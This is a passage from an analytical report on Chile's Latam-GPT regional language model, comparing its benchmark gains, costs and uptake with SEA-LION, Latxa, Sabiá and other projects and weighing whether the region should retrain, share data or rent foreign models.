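The team chose Gemma because its tokenizer handled the region's languages efficiently, as AI Singapore's William Tjhi explains in Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore makes AI more inclusive for Southeast Asia with Gemma 2*. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Singapore taps Alibaba Cloud to power Sea-Lion model*, the Qwen version can run on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory, which matters to small companies without large processors. Teo told Swissinfo that he chose Apertus because researchers sometimes need to know exactly what data a model was trained on.

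The choice of base model made a big difference to the results. In *SEA-LION*, Ng, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) adapted small versions of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 with the same 200 billion tokens. Before this, Meta's fine-tuned Llama scored 41.5 on SEA-HELM, AI Singapore's test suite for the region, and Google's fine-tuned Gemma scored 55.3. Afterwards, the Llama version scored 61.8 and the Gemma version 69.4. After months of work, the adapted Llama was therefore only 6.5 points ahead of the Gemma model that Google already offered for free.

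### How SEA-LION avoided much of the forgetting

Latam-GPT's scores fell on general tests, but both of Ng and colleagues' finished models did slightly better than Meta's and Google's versions on a set of English tests. The Llama version's average rose from 27.9 to 30.4. The team chose a text mix of 55% Southeast Asian languages, 25% English and 20% computer code after running small trials of 10 billion tokens each.

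It also merged models. If two models descend from the same base, their parameters line up one by one, so software can combine what each of them learned. In its simplest form, the calculation is

merged = base + a × (regional − base) + b × (instruct − base)

where "regional" is the model with the new text, "instruct" is the developer's own fine-tuned version, and a and b set how much of each to keep. The team used more elaborate methods that also deal with conflicts between the two sets of changes. Merging needs a lot of memory but almost no computing time, because nobody has to train anything.

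One merge with Meta's instruction-tuned Llama and two related models improved English instruction-following but lowered the regional average from 59.4 to 58.0, and the team needed further steps to recover it. Merging still seems an obvious thing for CENIA to try, because Latam-GPT and Meta's fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B have the same structure and come from the same base model. No merged version of Latam-GPT seems to be public.

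### What the newest SEA-LION gained, and where

*SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes two models, with 30 billion and 120 billion parameters. The larger model uses about 12 billion of its parameters for any one token. AI Singapore trained it on another 33.5 billion tokens, using 32 of Nvidia's H200 chips for 187 hours, or about 6,000 chip-hours. That would cost about $24,000 at the price assumed for Latam-GPT. Fine-tuning took roughly another 2,700 chip-hours. In that stage, the model generated answers and was trained towards the tokens that a much larger Nvidia model, with 550 billion parameters, would have chosen at each step.

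The larger model's average on SEA-HELM rose from 49.3 to 63.4, but the gains were uneven. Burmese and Tamil, which Nvidia's model handled badly, account for more than 60% of the total improvement across seven languages. Indonesian, which it already handled well, gained 2.3 points. The smaller model gained less overall and lost a fraction of a point in Thai.

The team identifies two limits. Nvidia's tokenizer splits Tamil, Khmer and Lao into about five times as many tokens as an earlier SEA-LION tokenizer did, so the same amount of training covers much less text. The extra pretraining text also contained no dedicated Filipino material. Both problems are probably less serious for Spanish, which commercial developers' tokenizers handle reasonably well.

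AI Singapore used its own test, SEA-HELM, as CENIA did with CHOCLO. But AI Singapore ran each model eight times, estimated the margins of error and keeps a public leaderboard. It also released the versions of both models from before fine-tuning, which CENIA hasn't done.

Brookings attributes SEA-LION's success to centralized governance and deep resources, which Latin America mostly lacks. That seems right, but centralization also leaves other Southeast Asian countries with less control. A ministry in Laos can download and adapt SEA-LION, but a Singaporean institution decides which languages get the most training text, much as CENIA does for Latam-GPT.

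### Latxa: a similar start, a much larger gain

Latxa is a family of models for Basque, which has under a million speakers. HiTZ, a research centre at the University of the Basque Country, trained the largest one from Meta's instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B, whereas CENIA started from the base version.

HiTZ's *Latxa-Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-v2* compares Latxa with Llama on tests in Basque. Latxa scored 73.3% on questions from past language-certificate exams, compared with 43.6% for Llama. It also scored higher on trivia (75.1% compared with 62.5%) and on practice questions for public-service jobs (73.4% compared with 63.3%). On one reading comprehension test, where Llama already scored 89%, Latxa's score was less than two points higher.

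The team also ran a public arena in which 1,680 participants compared models' answers and chose the ones they preferred. Latxa came third, behind Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o and ahead of every other model of its size. The result is impressive for a university group, but the two models that beat it are now old, and the arena doesn't show how Latxa would compare with the models available in December 2026.

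HiTZ lists about 16,000 chip-hours on Leonardo, a European public supercomputer in Italy. The chips were older Nvidia A100s, so by peak speed the work equals about 5,000 H200 chip-hours. The estimate for Latam-GPT's continued pretraining is 17 times that figure.

(Llama's naming rule applies to Latxa too, but HiTZ put "Latxa" first. CENIA was more obedient.)

Across the team's experiments, starting from an instruction-tuned model worked better than starting from a base model, even though the team had no instructions written in Basque. It used Basque text along with examples that Llama had generated. CENIA used the base model, so Latam-GPT may lack some of the general ability that Meta's fine-tuning brought out. Basque and Spanish differ enough that CENIA would have to test this itself.

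### Why the same method may gain more in Basque than in Spanish

A useful way to compare the projects is by how much of the gap to a perfect score each one closed. A model that goes from 60 to 70 points out of 100 has closed a quarter of its 40-point gap.

| Model and test | Before | After | Shortfall closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latxa, Basque certificate exams | 43.6 | 73.3 | 53% |
| Latxa, Basque trivia | 62.5 | 75.1 | 34% |
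| SEA-LION v4.8 120B, Tamil | 21.8 | 56.4 | 44% |
| SEA-LION v4.8 120B, Burmese | 5.0 | 31.4 | 28% |
| SEA-LION v4.8 120B, Indonesian | 70.8 | 73.1 | 8% |
| Latam-GPT, CHOCLO in Spanish | 37.6 | 39.5 | 3% |

The tests differ in difficulty and format, so the exact percentages don't mean much. Still, it is fairly clear that the same kind of training tends to bring larger gains in languages that the base model handled badly.

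The likely reason is that a model needs two things to answer a question. It has to understand the language, and it has to know the answer. Ignoring lucky guesses,

score ≈ share of questions it understands × share of those it can answer

Suppose a model could answer 80% of a set of questions if it understood them all, but it understands Basque well enough for only 60% of them. It would score 48%. If further training raises its understanding to 90%, its score rises to 72% without it learning any new facts, because it can now use more of what it read in English about chemistry or the Roman Empire to answer questions in Basque.

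In Spanish, most of that gain has already happened. Meta officially supports Spanish and Portuguese in Llama 3.1, but not Basque. If the model already understands 98% of the Spanish questions, perfect understanding would raise its score only from 78.4% to 80%. Any further gain has to come from teaching it new facts, which is slow because a fact such as the name of a festival in Paraguay helps with only one or two questions, while a grammar rule helps with thousands.

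But this can't be the whole explanation for Latam-GPT's small gain. On the cultural part of SEA-HELM, the large SEA-LION model rose from 48.8 to 67.9 in Indonesian, a language it already handled well. Some of that gain may have come from the 550-billion-parameter teacher or from better-formed answers, and the smaller SEA-LION gained only two points. Still, a model that already knows a language well can evidently improve somewhat on local culture.

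Another counterexample comes from Brazil, where the company Maritaca AI trained Meta's first Llama further on Portuguese text in 2023. It concluded that most of the benefit came from knowledge about Brazil rather than a better grasp of Portuguese. That Llama had been trained on little Portuguese, so further training had more to add than it would with today's models. Together, these results suggest that CENIA should expect smaller gains than HiTZ got, but could probably do better than 3%.

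By the same reasoning, Quechua, Guaraní and Mapudungun look like promising targets, because current models perform much worse in them than in Spanish. But finding enough text is difficult. HiTZ's original Basque corpus had about 4 billion tokens, from newspapers, encyclopedias and similar sources, and few Indigenous languages of the Americas have anything close to that much digital text.

### Was Latam-GPT the first?

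Florez calls Latam-GPT the "first foundational model trained in Latin America". Taken literally, the claim is wrong.

Around 2020, researchers at the University of Chile published BETO, a model they had trained from scratch on Spanish text. It is tiny by today's standards and analyses text rather than writing it. But when Stanford researchers introduced the term "foundation model" in 2021, they gave BERT, the Google model on which BETO is based, as an example. By that definition, Chile had a foundation model several years before CENIA began Latam-GPT.

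If "foundational model" means a large model that can write, as it arguably now usually does, then Brazil was first. Maritaca AI's Sabiá models date from 2023, and the largest had 65 billion parameters, nearly as many as Latam-GPT. The company made it in much the same way as Latam-GPT, though with only about 10 billion tokens of new text. On a collection of Portuguese tests, it performed about as well as GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT.

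Unlike Latam-GPT, Sabiá belongs to a company, Maritaca, which published the weights of the 7-billion-parameter version but not the 65-billion one, and sells access to its later models. So one can probably defend the narrower claim that Latam-GPT is the first large language model with downloadable weights that institutions from many Latin American countries built together.

### Other projects inside Latin America

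PatagonIA is a Chilean project that, like Latam-GPT, aims at regional knowledge, and it specializes in Chilean Spanish. The Chilean engineering institute ISCI built it with the Brazilian company WideLabs. Its base model, size and training data don't seem to be public. *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* says only that PatagonIA "supposedly" divides its work among specialized sub-networks.

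PatagonIA scored 82.0% on the researchers' Spanish-language questions about Latin American culture, below the 83.9% scored by Mistral-medium, a general model. The researchers also write that PatagonIA didn't outperform GPT-4.1-mini, but their table lists GPT-4.1-mini slightly lower, at 81.5%, a difference small enough to be chance.

PatagonIA also did better on questions about Spain (86.9%) than on questions about Latin America. This is a little disappointing for a model specialized in Chilean Spanish, though a score for the Chilean questions alone would be a fairer test, because a model can use Chilean Spanish well without knowing much about other Latin American countries.

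The row for Latam-GPT is blank, but the researchers thank the PatagonIA and Latam-GPT teams for sharing their models' results. So CENIA apparently had some scores on this test by March 2026, nearly three months before anyone could download the model.

Brazil has by far the largest public plan. The government announced an AI programme of about 23 billion reais ($4 billion) for 2024 to 2028, which includes a powerful supercomputer and language models in Portuguese. It is unclear how much of the money has gone to language models. If even 1% did, that would be more than 70 times Latam-GPT's initial budget, and Brazil would have less reason to rely on a model coordinated from Santiago.

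Uruguay's plans are more modest. Its national AI centre opened on 7 September 2026 and plans specialized language models for areas such as health, farming and education, as Barrios (2026) reports in *Centro Nacional de IA busca generar "conocimiento profundo"*. The centre's director, Diego Garagorry, says Uruguay doesn't intend to compete on scale, which is sensible for a country of 3.5 million people. A hospital can also test a narrow medical model much more easily than a general one. The centre could in principle build on Latam-GPT but isn't obliged to.

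### The models side by side

In this table, "added" means tokens used to train an existing model further. Most of the figures for public money cover whole programmes rather than single models.

| Model | Base | Parameters | Training tokens | Public money | What is released | Who governs it | Best evidence of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latam-GPT 1.0 | Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 297 billion added | Part of an initial $550,000; later total unclear | Final weights, test questions | CENIA, in Chile | 1.9 points above Llama on CHOCLO |
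| Apertus 1.5 | None | 8 and 70 billion | 19 and 17 trillion | 20 million francs and over 10 million chip-hours | Weights, data, code | Swiss public universities and CSCS | Better Romansh translation (version 1.0); use in Ticino |
| Salamandra | None | 7 billion in the version tested | About 13 trillion | Spanish and EU funds, amount unknown | Weights, code | Barcelona Supercomputing Center | Unclear; weak in the Swiss team's tests |
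| SEA-LION v4.8 | Nemotron 3 | 30 and 120 billion | 150 and 33.5 billion added | S$70 million, shared with MERaLiON | Weights before and after fine-tuning, training settings | AI Singapore | 14 points above its base on SEA-HELM |
| Latxa 70B v2 | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 70 billion | Unknown; original corpus about 4 billion | Basque, Spanish and EU grants, amount unknown | Weights, corpus, code, people's ratings | University of the Basque Country | 30 points above Llama on Basque exams |
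| InkubaLM | None | 0.4 billion | 2.4 billion | Unknown | Weights, data | Lelapa AI, a company | Unclear |
| South Korea's programme | None allowed | Varies | Varies | Several hundred million dollars planned | Varies by team | Science ministry and companies | Too early to say |
| Sabiá (2023) | First Llama | 65 billion | About 10 billion added | None known | Weights of a smaller version only | Maritaca AI, a company | Level with GPT-3.5 in Portuguese |
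| PatagonIA | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | ISCI and WideLabs | 82.0% on LatamQA |

CENIA got much of Latam-GPT's text from partners, whereas Apertus relies on public web data and SEA-LION drew largely on web crawls and other open collections. No other project in the table seems to have collected so much from so many institutions in different countries. If the partners' archives contain facts that other models lack, CENIA will have an advantage that a richer team can't get just by renting more chips, though the test scores so far don't show this.

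The Swiss and Singaporean teams also know roughly what their budgets will be next year. The Apertus team has announced version 2.0 for 2027, and AI Singapore released two new generations of SEA-LION between May and September 2026. CENIA depends on short-term grants and credits, so it can hardly promise a date for its next version or a regular release schedule.

Latam-GPT's small budget is a good reason for not training a model from scratch, but a weaker one for publishing so little. HiTZ used far less computing power than CENIA and still released its corpus, its code and the ratings from its arena. Some of CENIA's archives may have legal restrictions that Basque newspapers don't, but CENIA could publish the model's learning rate, the mix of languages in its training text and a table of test scores in two pages.

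## Should the region train a model, share data or rent?

Sharing data looks like the best use of the next half-million dollars, partly because hardly anyone seems to be using version 1.0 of Latam-GPT. Public bodies can rent foreign models for most of their work, and CENIA can retrain a model if a small trial shows that it would be worth the money.

### Who has used Latam-GPT since June

In late July, Latam-GPT's Hugging Face page showed 891 downloads and 41 likes for the main model. Hugging Face normally counts only the previous 30 days, so the total since release was probably higher. Wayra, the team's small text filter, had about 1,980 downloads, perhaps because it runs on an ordinary laptop. Switzerland's Apertus averaged more than 300,000 downloads a month in its first year. Apertus also comes in a small version, and automated systems often download small models repeatedly. The comparison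 therefore exaggerates the difference in real use, though probably not by a factor of several hundred.

A low download count doesn't rule out wide use, because a company can download the model once and serve thousands of people, and developers can use it through Featherless AI without downloading it. But nobody seems to have announced a finished product. At the end of October, TeleSemana noted that the Microsoft agreement had not yet led to a finished application for companies or users. The case studies in education, health and public services are still plans, and no school or hospital seems to have publicly signed up. There is also no public information on whether Digevo's customer-service bots are running.

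The municipal pilots are harder to trace. Brookings wrote in November 2025 that several Chilean municipalities were testing Latam-GPT to reduce school dropout and improve public health services. That was six months before anyone could download the model, so they must have been using an unreleased version or preparing to use one. CENIA's count of 15 municipal projects includes some that use the model "indirectly", which is too vague to show how they use it.

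No municipality seems to have published any results, such as dropout rates or waiting times. Some of this delay is reasonable. Chile's school year runs from March to December, so a pilot that began in March 2026 would only now have a full year of data. A convincing result would also need a comparison with similar schools that didn't use the model, because attendance changes for many other reasons.

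CENIA is also a partner in a rural programme that *Comunidades Conectadas* (Torres Macho and Durán, 2026) presented in April. One project is designed to let farming cooperatives keep their accounts by speaking into a phone, and another uses sensors and satellite images to warn farmers about pests and bad weather. It isn't clear that either project uses Latam-GPT, whose weights came out almost two months later.

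The best evidence that outsiders have tried the model is a complaint on Hugging Face, where a user who lists chatbots as an interest joined a discussion of the bug that makes the model repeat the word "assistant". Someone from the project had also joined by late July, but the model's files hadn't changed since 8 June.

Brookings foresaw that developers would build on a model only if users would switch to it, and that users would switch only if the tools were better. The test scores so far give few users a reason to switch.

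### How much sovereignty can the region afford?

Since the release, commentators have argued about which kinds of sovereign AI are within reach. Martín (2026), a former head of Telefónica Chile, titled his piece *La IA soberana que sí podemos tener* ("The sovereign AI that we can have"). In *La receta para una inteligencia artificial con sabor latinoamericano*, Giandana Gigena (2026) of the digital-rights group Access Now used the launch to ask which steps in technical innovation the region should prioritize.

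El Mostrador's *¿Puede Chile aumentar su productividad sin construir soberanía en IA?* (2026), a Chilean column, defines sovereignty as the capacity to decide, which doesn't require making everything in Chile or competing with frontier models. El Financiero's *La soberanía en materia de IA es una ilusión*, a Costa Rican opinion piece, calls AI sovereignty an illusion because no country controls the whole chain, but that only rules out full self-sufficiency. A country can still have more or less capacity to decide, so it makes sense to ask which spending would increase it most.

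### Training again on a newer base

CENIA could repeat with a newer base model what it did with Llama. A base of around 30 billion parameters would keep the main training run to about $155,000 or less, and the new model would start with much better maths and general knowledge.

Brookings describes a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA. Ordinary training can change every number in a model's tables of weights. LoRA leaves a table W as it is and trains two much thinner tables, B and A, whose product the software adds to it:

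adapted W = W + B × A

Many of the large tables in Llama 70B have 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or about 67 million numbers. An adapter can store the changes to one of them as two smaller tables, B with 16 columns and A with 16 rows, which together have only 262,144 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Brookings imagines separate adapters for Argentine tax filings, Brazil's Pix payments and Chile's public health insurer. Each country could maintain a small file on top of a shared model. Training an adapter tends to teach a model fewer new facts than full training, but the model also tends to forget less, and forgetting was a problem in version 1.0.

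The case for training a model is strongest if it includes the skills people gain, because it is hard to learn how to run a long training job without doing it. Rivero argues that Latam-GPT's value lies in regional capacity, and that developers could use it for work that foreign companies may neglect, such as preserving Indigenous languages or advising on local farming problems.

Some of Rivero's evidence is out of date or was premature. He credits the project with the first high-performance computing infrastructure for AI research in several countries, and he treats the centre in Arica as already able to train large models, but its supercomputer still doesn't seem to be running. The research networks and practical training are better evidence because neither depends on that machine.

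Computing power would limit how often the region could train. According to El Economista, the 2026 regional AI index found 8.5 graphics chips per million people in Latin America, compared with an average of 244.7 across Germany, Spain, Estonia, Portugal and Singapore. If 8.5 is the rate for the whole population, the region has about 5,500 of these chips, and the 19 countries outside Brazil have fewer than 700 between them. A month-long training run on 128 chips would use nearly a fifth of those 700. Juan Moscoso, a sales manager at the chip company AMD, has proposed a regional system for sharing access. He has an interest in more computing, but the idea is sensible because there are so few chips outside Brazil.

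### Is Latam-GPT another UNASUR cable?

Rivero warns that Latam-GPT could end up like the UNASUR fibre-optic network, a regional project that governments announced and never built. He concedes that the two differ in scale and governance, and the differences mostly favour Latam-GPT. A corpus is useful at half its planned size and a library in Peru can contribute to it without a treaty, whereas a cable is useless until it reaches the other end and needs permission from both sides to cross a border. Latam-GPT has also already produced something that people can download.

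The two projects look more alike in that both depend on governments that may lose interest. Boric left office a month after launching Latam-GPT, and his successor hasn't announced money for another version.

Other governments are also slow to pay for their AI plans. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Modelo de referencia para políticas de IA en el sector público* repeats the 2025 regional index's phrase for this, "mucho plan y poca acción" (much planning and little action). A strategy that needs a large payment every two years is therefore riskier than one that can continue on a reduced budget.

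### Sharing the data

vgaraujov, who seems to have published research with Soto and so is hardly a hostile critic, asks whether the region needs to train a model at all, or to curate data that can shape any model. New open-weight models soon replace old ones. A good archive of Peruvian traditions will be as useful to a model in 2030 as it is now, so the corpus should outlast the weights.

CENIA could share the data in two ways. It could publish the corpus for other developers to train on, or it could keep the text in a searchable store and supply passages when someone asks a question, which is called retrieval. Suppose a pupil asks how the siege of Chillán ended:

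1. The software turns the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It has already done the same for every paragraph in the archive.
2. It compares the question's list q with each paragraph's list d, usually with the formula similarity = (q · d) ÷ (|q| × |d|). The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and near 0 if they have nothing to do with each other.
3. It takes the closest few paragraphs, perhaps including one about José Miguel Carrera's troops giving up the siege in August 1813, and places them in front of the question.
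4. The model writes an answer from those paragraphs and links to the source.

Any model can do the last step, whether Latam-GPT, Gemma or ChatGPT. A library that finds a mistake can correct one paragraph without retraining the model. It can also withdraw a document, which it can't do once Latam-GPT has been trained on it.

Retrieval also promises much larger gains in accuracy than further training has given so far. Suppose a model answers 40% of regional questions correctly on its own, which is close to Latam-GPT's score on CHOCLO. Suppose the search finds the right passage 80% of the time and the model then answers correctly in 95% of cases. Its score would be

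0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 40% = 84%

If further training raised the 40% to 42%, the total would rise from 84% to 84.4%. If a better search found the right passage 90% of the time, the total would reach 89.5%. These inputs are guesses, but Poulenard and colleagues measured a jump of similar size with a small model. Most of the accuracy comes from retrieval when the archive contains a written answer to the question.

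The Open Knowledge Foundation, which promotes open public data, is testing a version of this with official statistics. Del Boca and Vázquez (2026), in *IA Trazable para datos públicos*, describe a pilot in Uruguay and have published code for a similar one in Brazil. When a user asks a question, the model chooses a prepared tool, which fetches the figures from the public data. The model then explains them, with tables or charts and a link to the source. The tools use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software, so a government could change its model without rebuilding the whole system.

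Del Boca and Vázquez chose prepared tools because they found that models write poor database queries and will force an answer out of almost any data. The newest models probably write better queries than this suggests, but the risk of forced answers is still a good reason to show people the source. In the pilots, experts who tried the system noticed that missing answers usually meant missing data, which encouraged them to add more. Testing was slow because someone who knew the subject had to check the answers. The team planned to publish a reusable toolkit after the pilots.

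Retrieval is weaker when nobody knows that something needs looking up, as in Soto's example of the school that gets George Washington. A teacher who asks for a story about leadership hasn't mentioned Latin America, so the software may not search the regional archive, and the model will use whatever its training makes most likely. To change that, somebody has to train the model on regional text or give it standing instructions. This is a good reason to publish the corpus for training as well as for retrieval.

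Sharing data also takes more work than putting files online. ILIA (2025), the previous year's regional index, found that countries had improved their capacity to manage data but that availability had mostly stagnated. Differences in national rules also make it hard to combine data across borders. Much of the cost would be for lawyers and archivists.

### Would foreign companies gain more than the region?

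If CENIA publishes the corpus, Google and OpenAI can download it the same day. They would probably gain less than people fear, because 297 billion tokens would add only 2% to a training set of 15 trillion, and some of that text may already be on the public web. A company would earn little extra from giving a pupil in Lima a better answer about Peru, but the pupil would still benefit. Since most people in the region use foreign models, improving those models would correct more mistakes about Latin America than any likely version of Latam-GPT.

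The answer changes if the aim is to depend less on foreign AI companies. Sharing CENIA's data with them would help their services handle regional topics better, which would give people another reason to keep using them. CENIA would also be giving away data that the companies might have paid for.

A licence could recover part of that. CENIA could borrow Meta's idea and make the corpus free for everyone except companies above a certain size, which would have to negotiate. It shouldn't charge so much that the companies with the most users ignore the corpus. It could ask them to publish their models' scores for each Latin American country instead of paying. The licence would be difficult to enforce because CENIA can't see what a closed model was trained on. CENIA could hide a few invented sentences in the corpus and check whether a model completes them, but that would catch only careless companies.

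If CENIA publishes every question in its CHOCLO and Trueque test sets, developers can train on the answers, and scores will rise without the models getting much better at answering other questions. It hasn't released them all yet, so it could keep the rest secret and test new models on them. That would give the region an independent way to judge foreign products for very little money.

### Renting, and teaching people to use what they rent

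A public body can subscribe to a frontier model and immediately start using it for paperwork, translation or software, without chips, a corpus or a team that can train models. It can spend the money it saves on teaching its staff, which Chile has some experience of doing.

A Chilean programme trained company managers in adopting AI and compared their firms with a control group. According to AChM's *Hazlo con IA* (2025), a presentation from Chile's association of municipalities, the trained companies adopted 1.37 more AI tools on average. Their understanding of AI rose by 25%, compared with 5% in the control group, and their comfort with it rose by 28%, compared with 16%. This evidence is stronger than any available for the use of Latam-GPT, though higher adoption doesn't show that the companies got more done.

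Online courses can also reach many people quickly. In *Inteligencia artificial en América Latina y el Caribe*, CENIA's executive director, Durán Rojas (2025), reports that a workplace training site gained 70,000 users in its first three months. Users completed 49,000 courses and passed 18,000 of them (37%). Those 18,000 passes are a far larger public result than anything Latam-GPT has so far.

Subscriptions may be too expensive for many people. TeleSemana's *ILIA 2026* (2026) lists the affordability of paid AI tools as a barrier, and the 2026 index now measures it. A ministry can pay for its staff, but renting won't help much for a small shop or a rural family that can't afford the monthly fee.

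CENIA replies that its work isn't meant to replace these services. Bove (2026), in *Inteligencia artificial*, reports an interview with La Nación in which Durán explained why CENIA doesn't seek to compete with other initiatives. In an interview that Rivero quotes, Soto defends having a regional model, saying that the large foreign ones "cannot cover all aspects relevant to our reality". Both positions are reasonable, but a ministry with one small budget may still have to choose between a subscription and a contribution to Latam-GPT.

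### What falling prices change

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If a supplier passed on the full saving, a service that costs $100,000 this year would cost about $7,700 next year and $600 the year after. This rate of decline makes it unwise to sign a long contract at today's price, or to buy many chips for work that a much smaller model may soon do.

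But falling prices favour closed services less than they seem to, because open-weight models are getting cheaper to run too. An agency that hosts its own model can save money in the same way by switching to a smaller one. The figure also measures the cost of reaching a fixed score, and most users will want a better model each year, so their bills may hardly fall. A supplier with no serious rival in a ministry can keep more of the savings.

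The price of renting a model doesn't reflect the harm that losing the service could do. *México necesita una inteligencia artificial que pueda seguir funcionando* (Muñoz, 2026) argues that Mexico should invest in AI because strategic services must keep running through international crises. A hospital that uses a foreign model only to tidy up letters can manage without it for a week, but one that uses it to assign beds would have a serious problem.

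A fallback doesn't have to be a Latin American model, though. *IA Dependencia Consciente* (Amigo, 2026), a Chilean think-tank paper whose title means "conscious dependence", points to GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download. The Chinese company Z.ai released it on 30 June, and specialist media put it close to Anthropic's Claude Mythos in advanced programming.

Sharing the fallback would make it much cheaper for each agency. Suppose an agency would lose $50,000 a day without its AI service and need 14 days to replace it, losing $700,000 in total. If there is a 2% chance of this each year, the expected loss is $14,000 a year, too little to justify spending about $70,000 a year to host a 70-billion-parameter model on two chips. Five such agencies sharing one system would roughly break even. They should also practise switching to it, since an untested backup may not work when they need it.

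### Can the region keep its skills without training runs?

The region can keep most of its AI engineering skills on a small budget. Engineers can practise cleaning text, writing tests, building retrieval systems and training adapters, which are also the skills that public bodies are most likely to need. Training across many servers, where a fault in one can stop the whole job, is a harder skill to keep. People who did this once in 2025 will be out of practice by 2028, and the software will have changed.

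They don't need a full run to stay in practice. One day on 128 rented chips would cost

128 × 24 hours × $4 = about $12,300

which is enough time to start a job, deliberately break it and recover. A team could do this twice a year, alongside smaller experiments. It wouldn't learn everything that goes wrong in the fourth week of a run, but it would be much better prepared than a team that only buys subscriptions.

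Retaining engineers is harder than keeping their skills up. TeleSemana reports that 65% of the countries in the 2026 index have at least one specialized AI research centre, seven percentage points more than in the previous edition, so there are more places where engineers could work. An engineer would probably stay longer for a steady salary maintaining data and testing models than for a month of exciting work every two years.

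### What fits together

CENIA can't both publish the corpus for everyone and sell exclusive access to it, and a ministry that signs a long exclusive contract loses much of the benefit of having a fallback. Otherwise the strategies combine well. At the prices assumed here, a budget the size of Latam-GPT's original $550,000 could cover all of this:

| Use of the money | Cost |
|---|---|
| Three trial runs of 10 billion tokens on different base models | $15,000 |
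| Two one-day exercises on 128 chips | $25,000 |
| One full run on a base of about 30 billion parameters, if the trials justify it | $155,000 |
| A year of hosting on two H200 chips | $70,000 |
| People to clear, catalogue and maintain the data and tests | $285,000 |

Agencies would pay for subscriptions from their own budgets. *Inteligencia artificial local y contextual*, from the regional internet governance forum LACIGF, recommends pooling infrastructure, data, talent and computing because no country in the region can match the big technology powers alone. Sharing data and tests is the easiest way to start, since a catalogue can grow one library at a time and countries don't have to wait for those that join late.

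Before paying for the full run, CENIA should use the unpublished questions to compare the new base model with a version that has had some regional training, giving both the same retrieval. Teachers from several countries should also compare the two models' answers to ordinary requests, such as the one for a story about leadership, where retrieval helps least. If the models score about the same and the teachers can't tell their answers apart, the $155,000 would be better spent on the archives.
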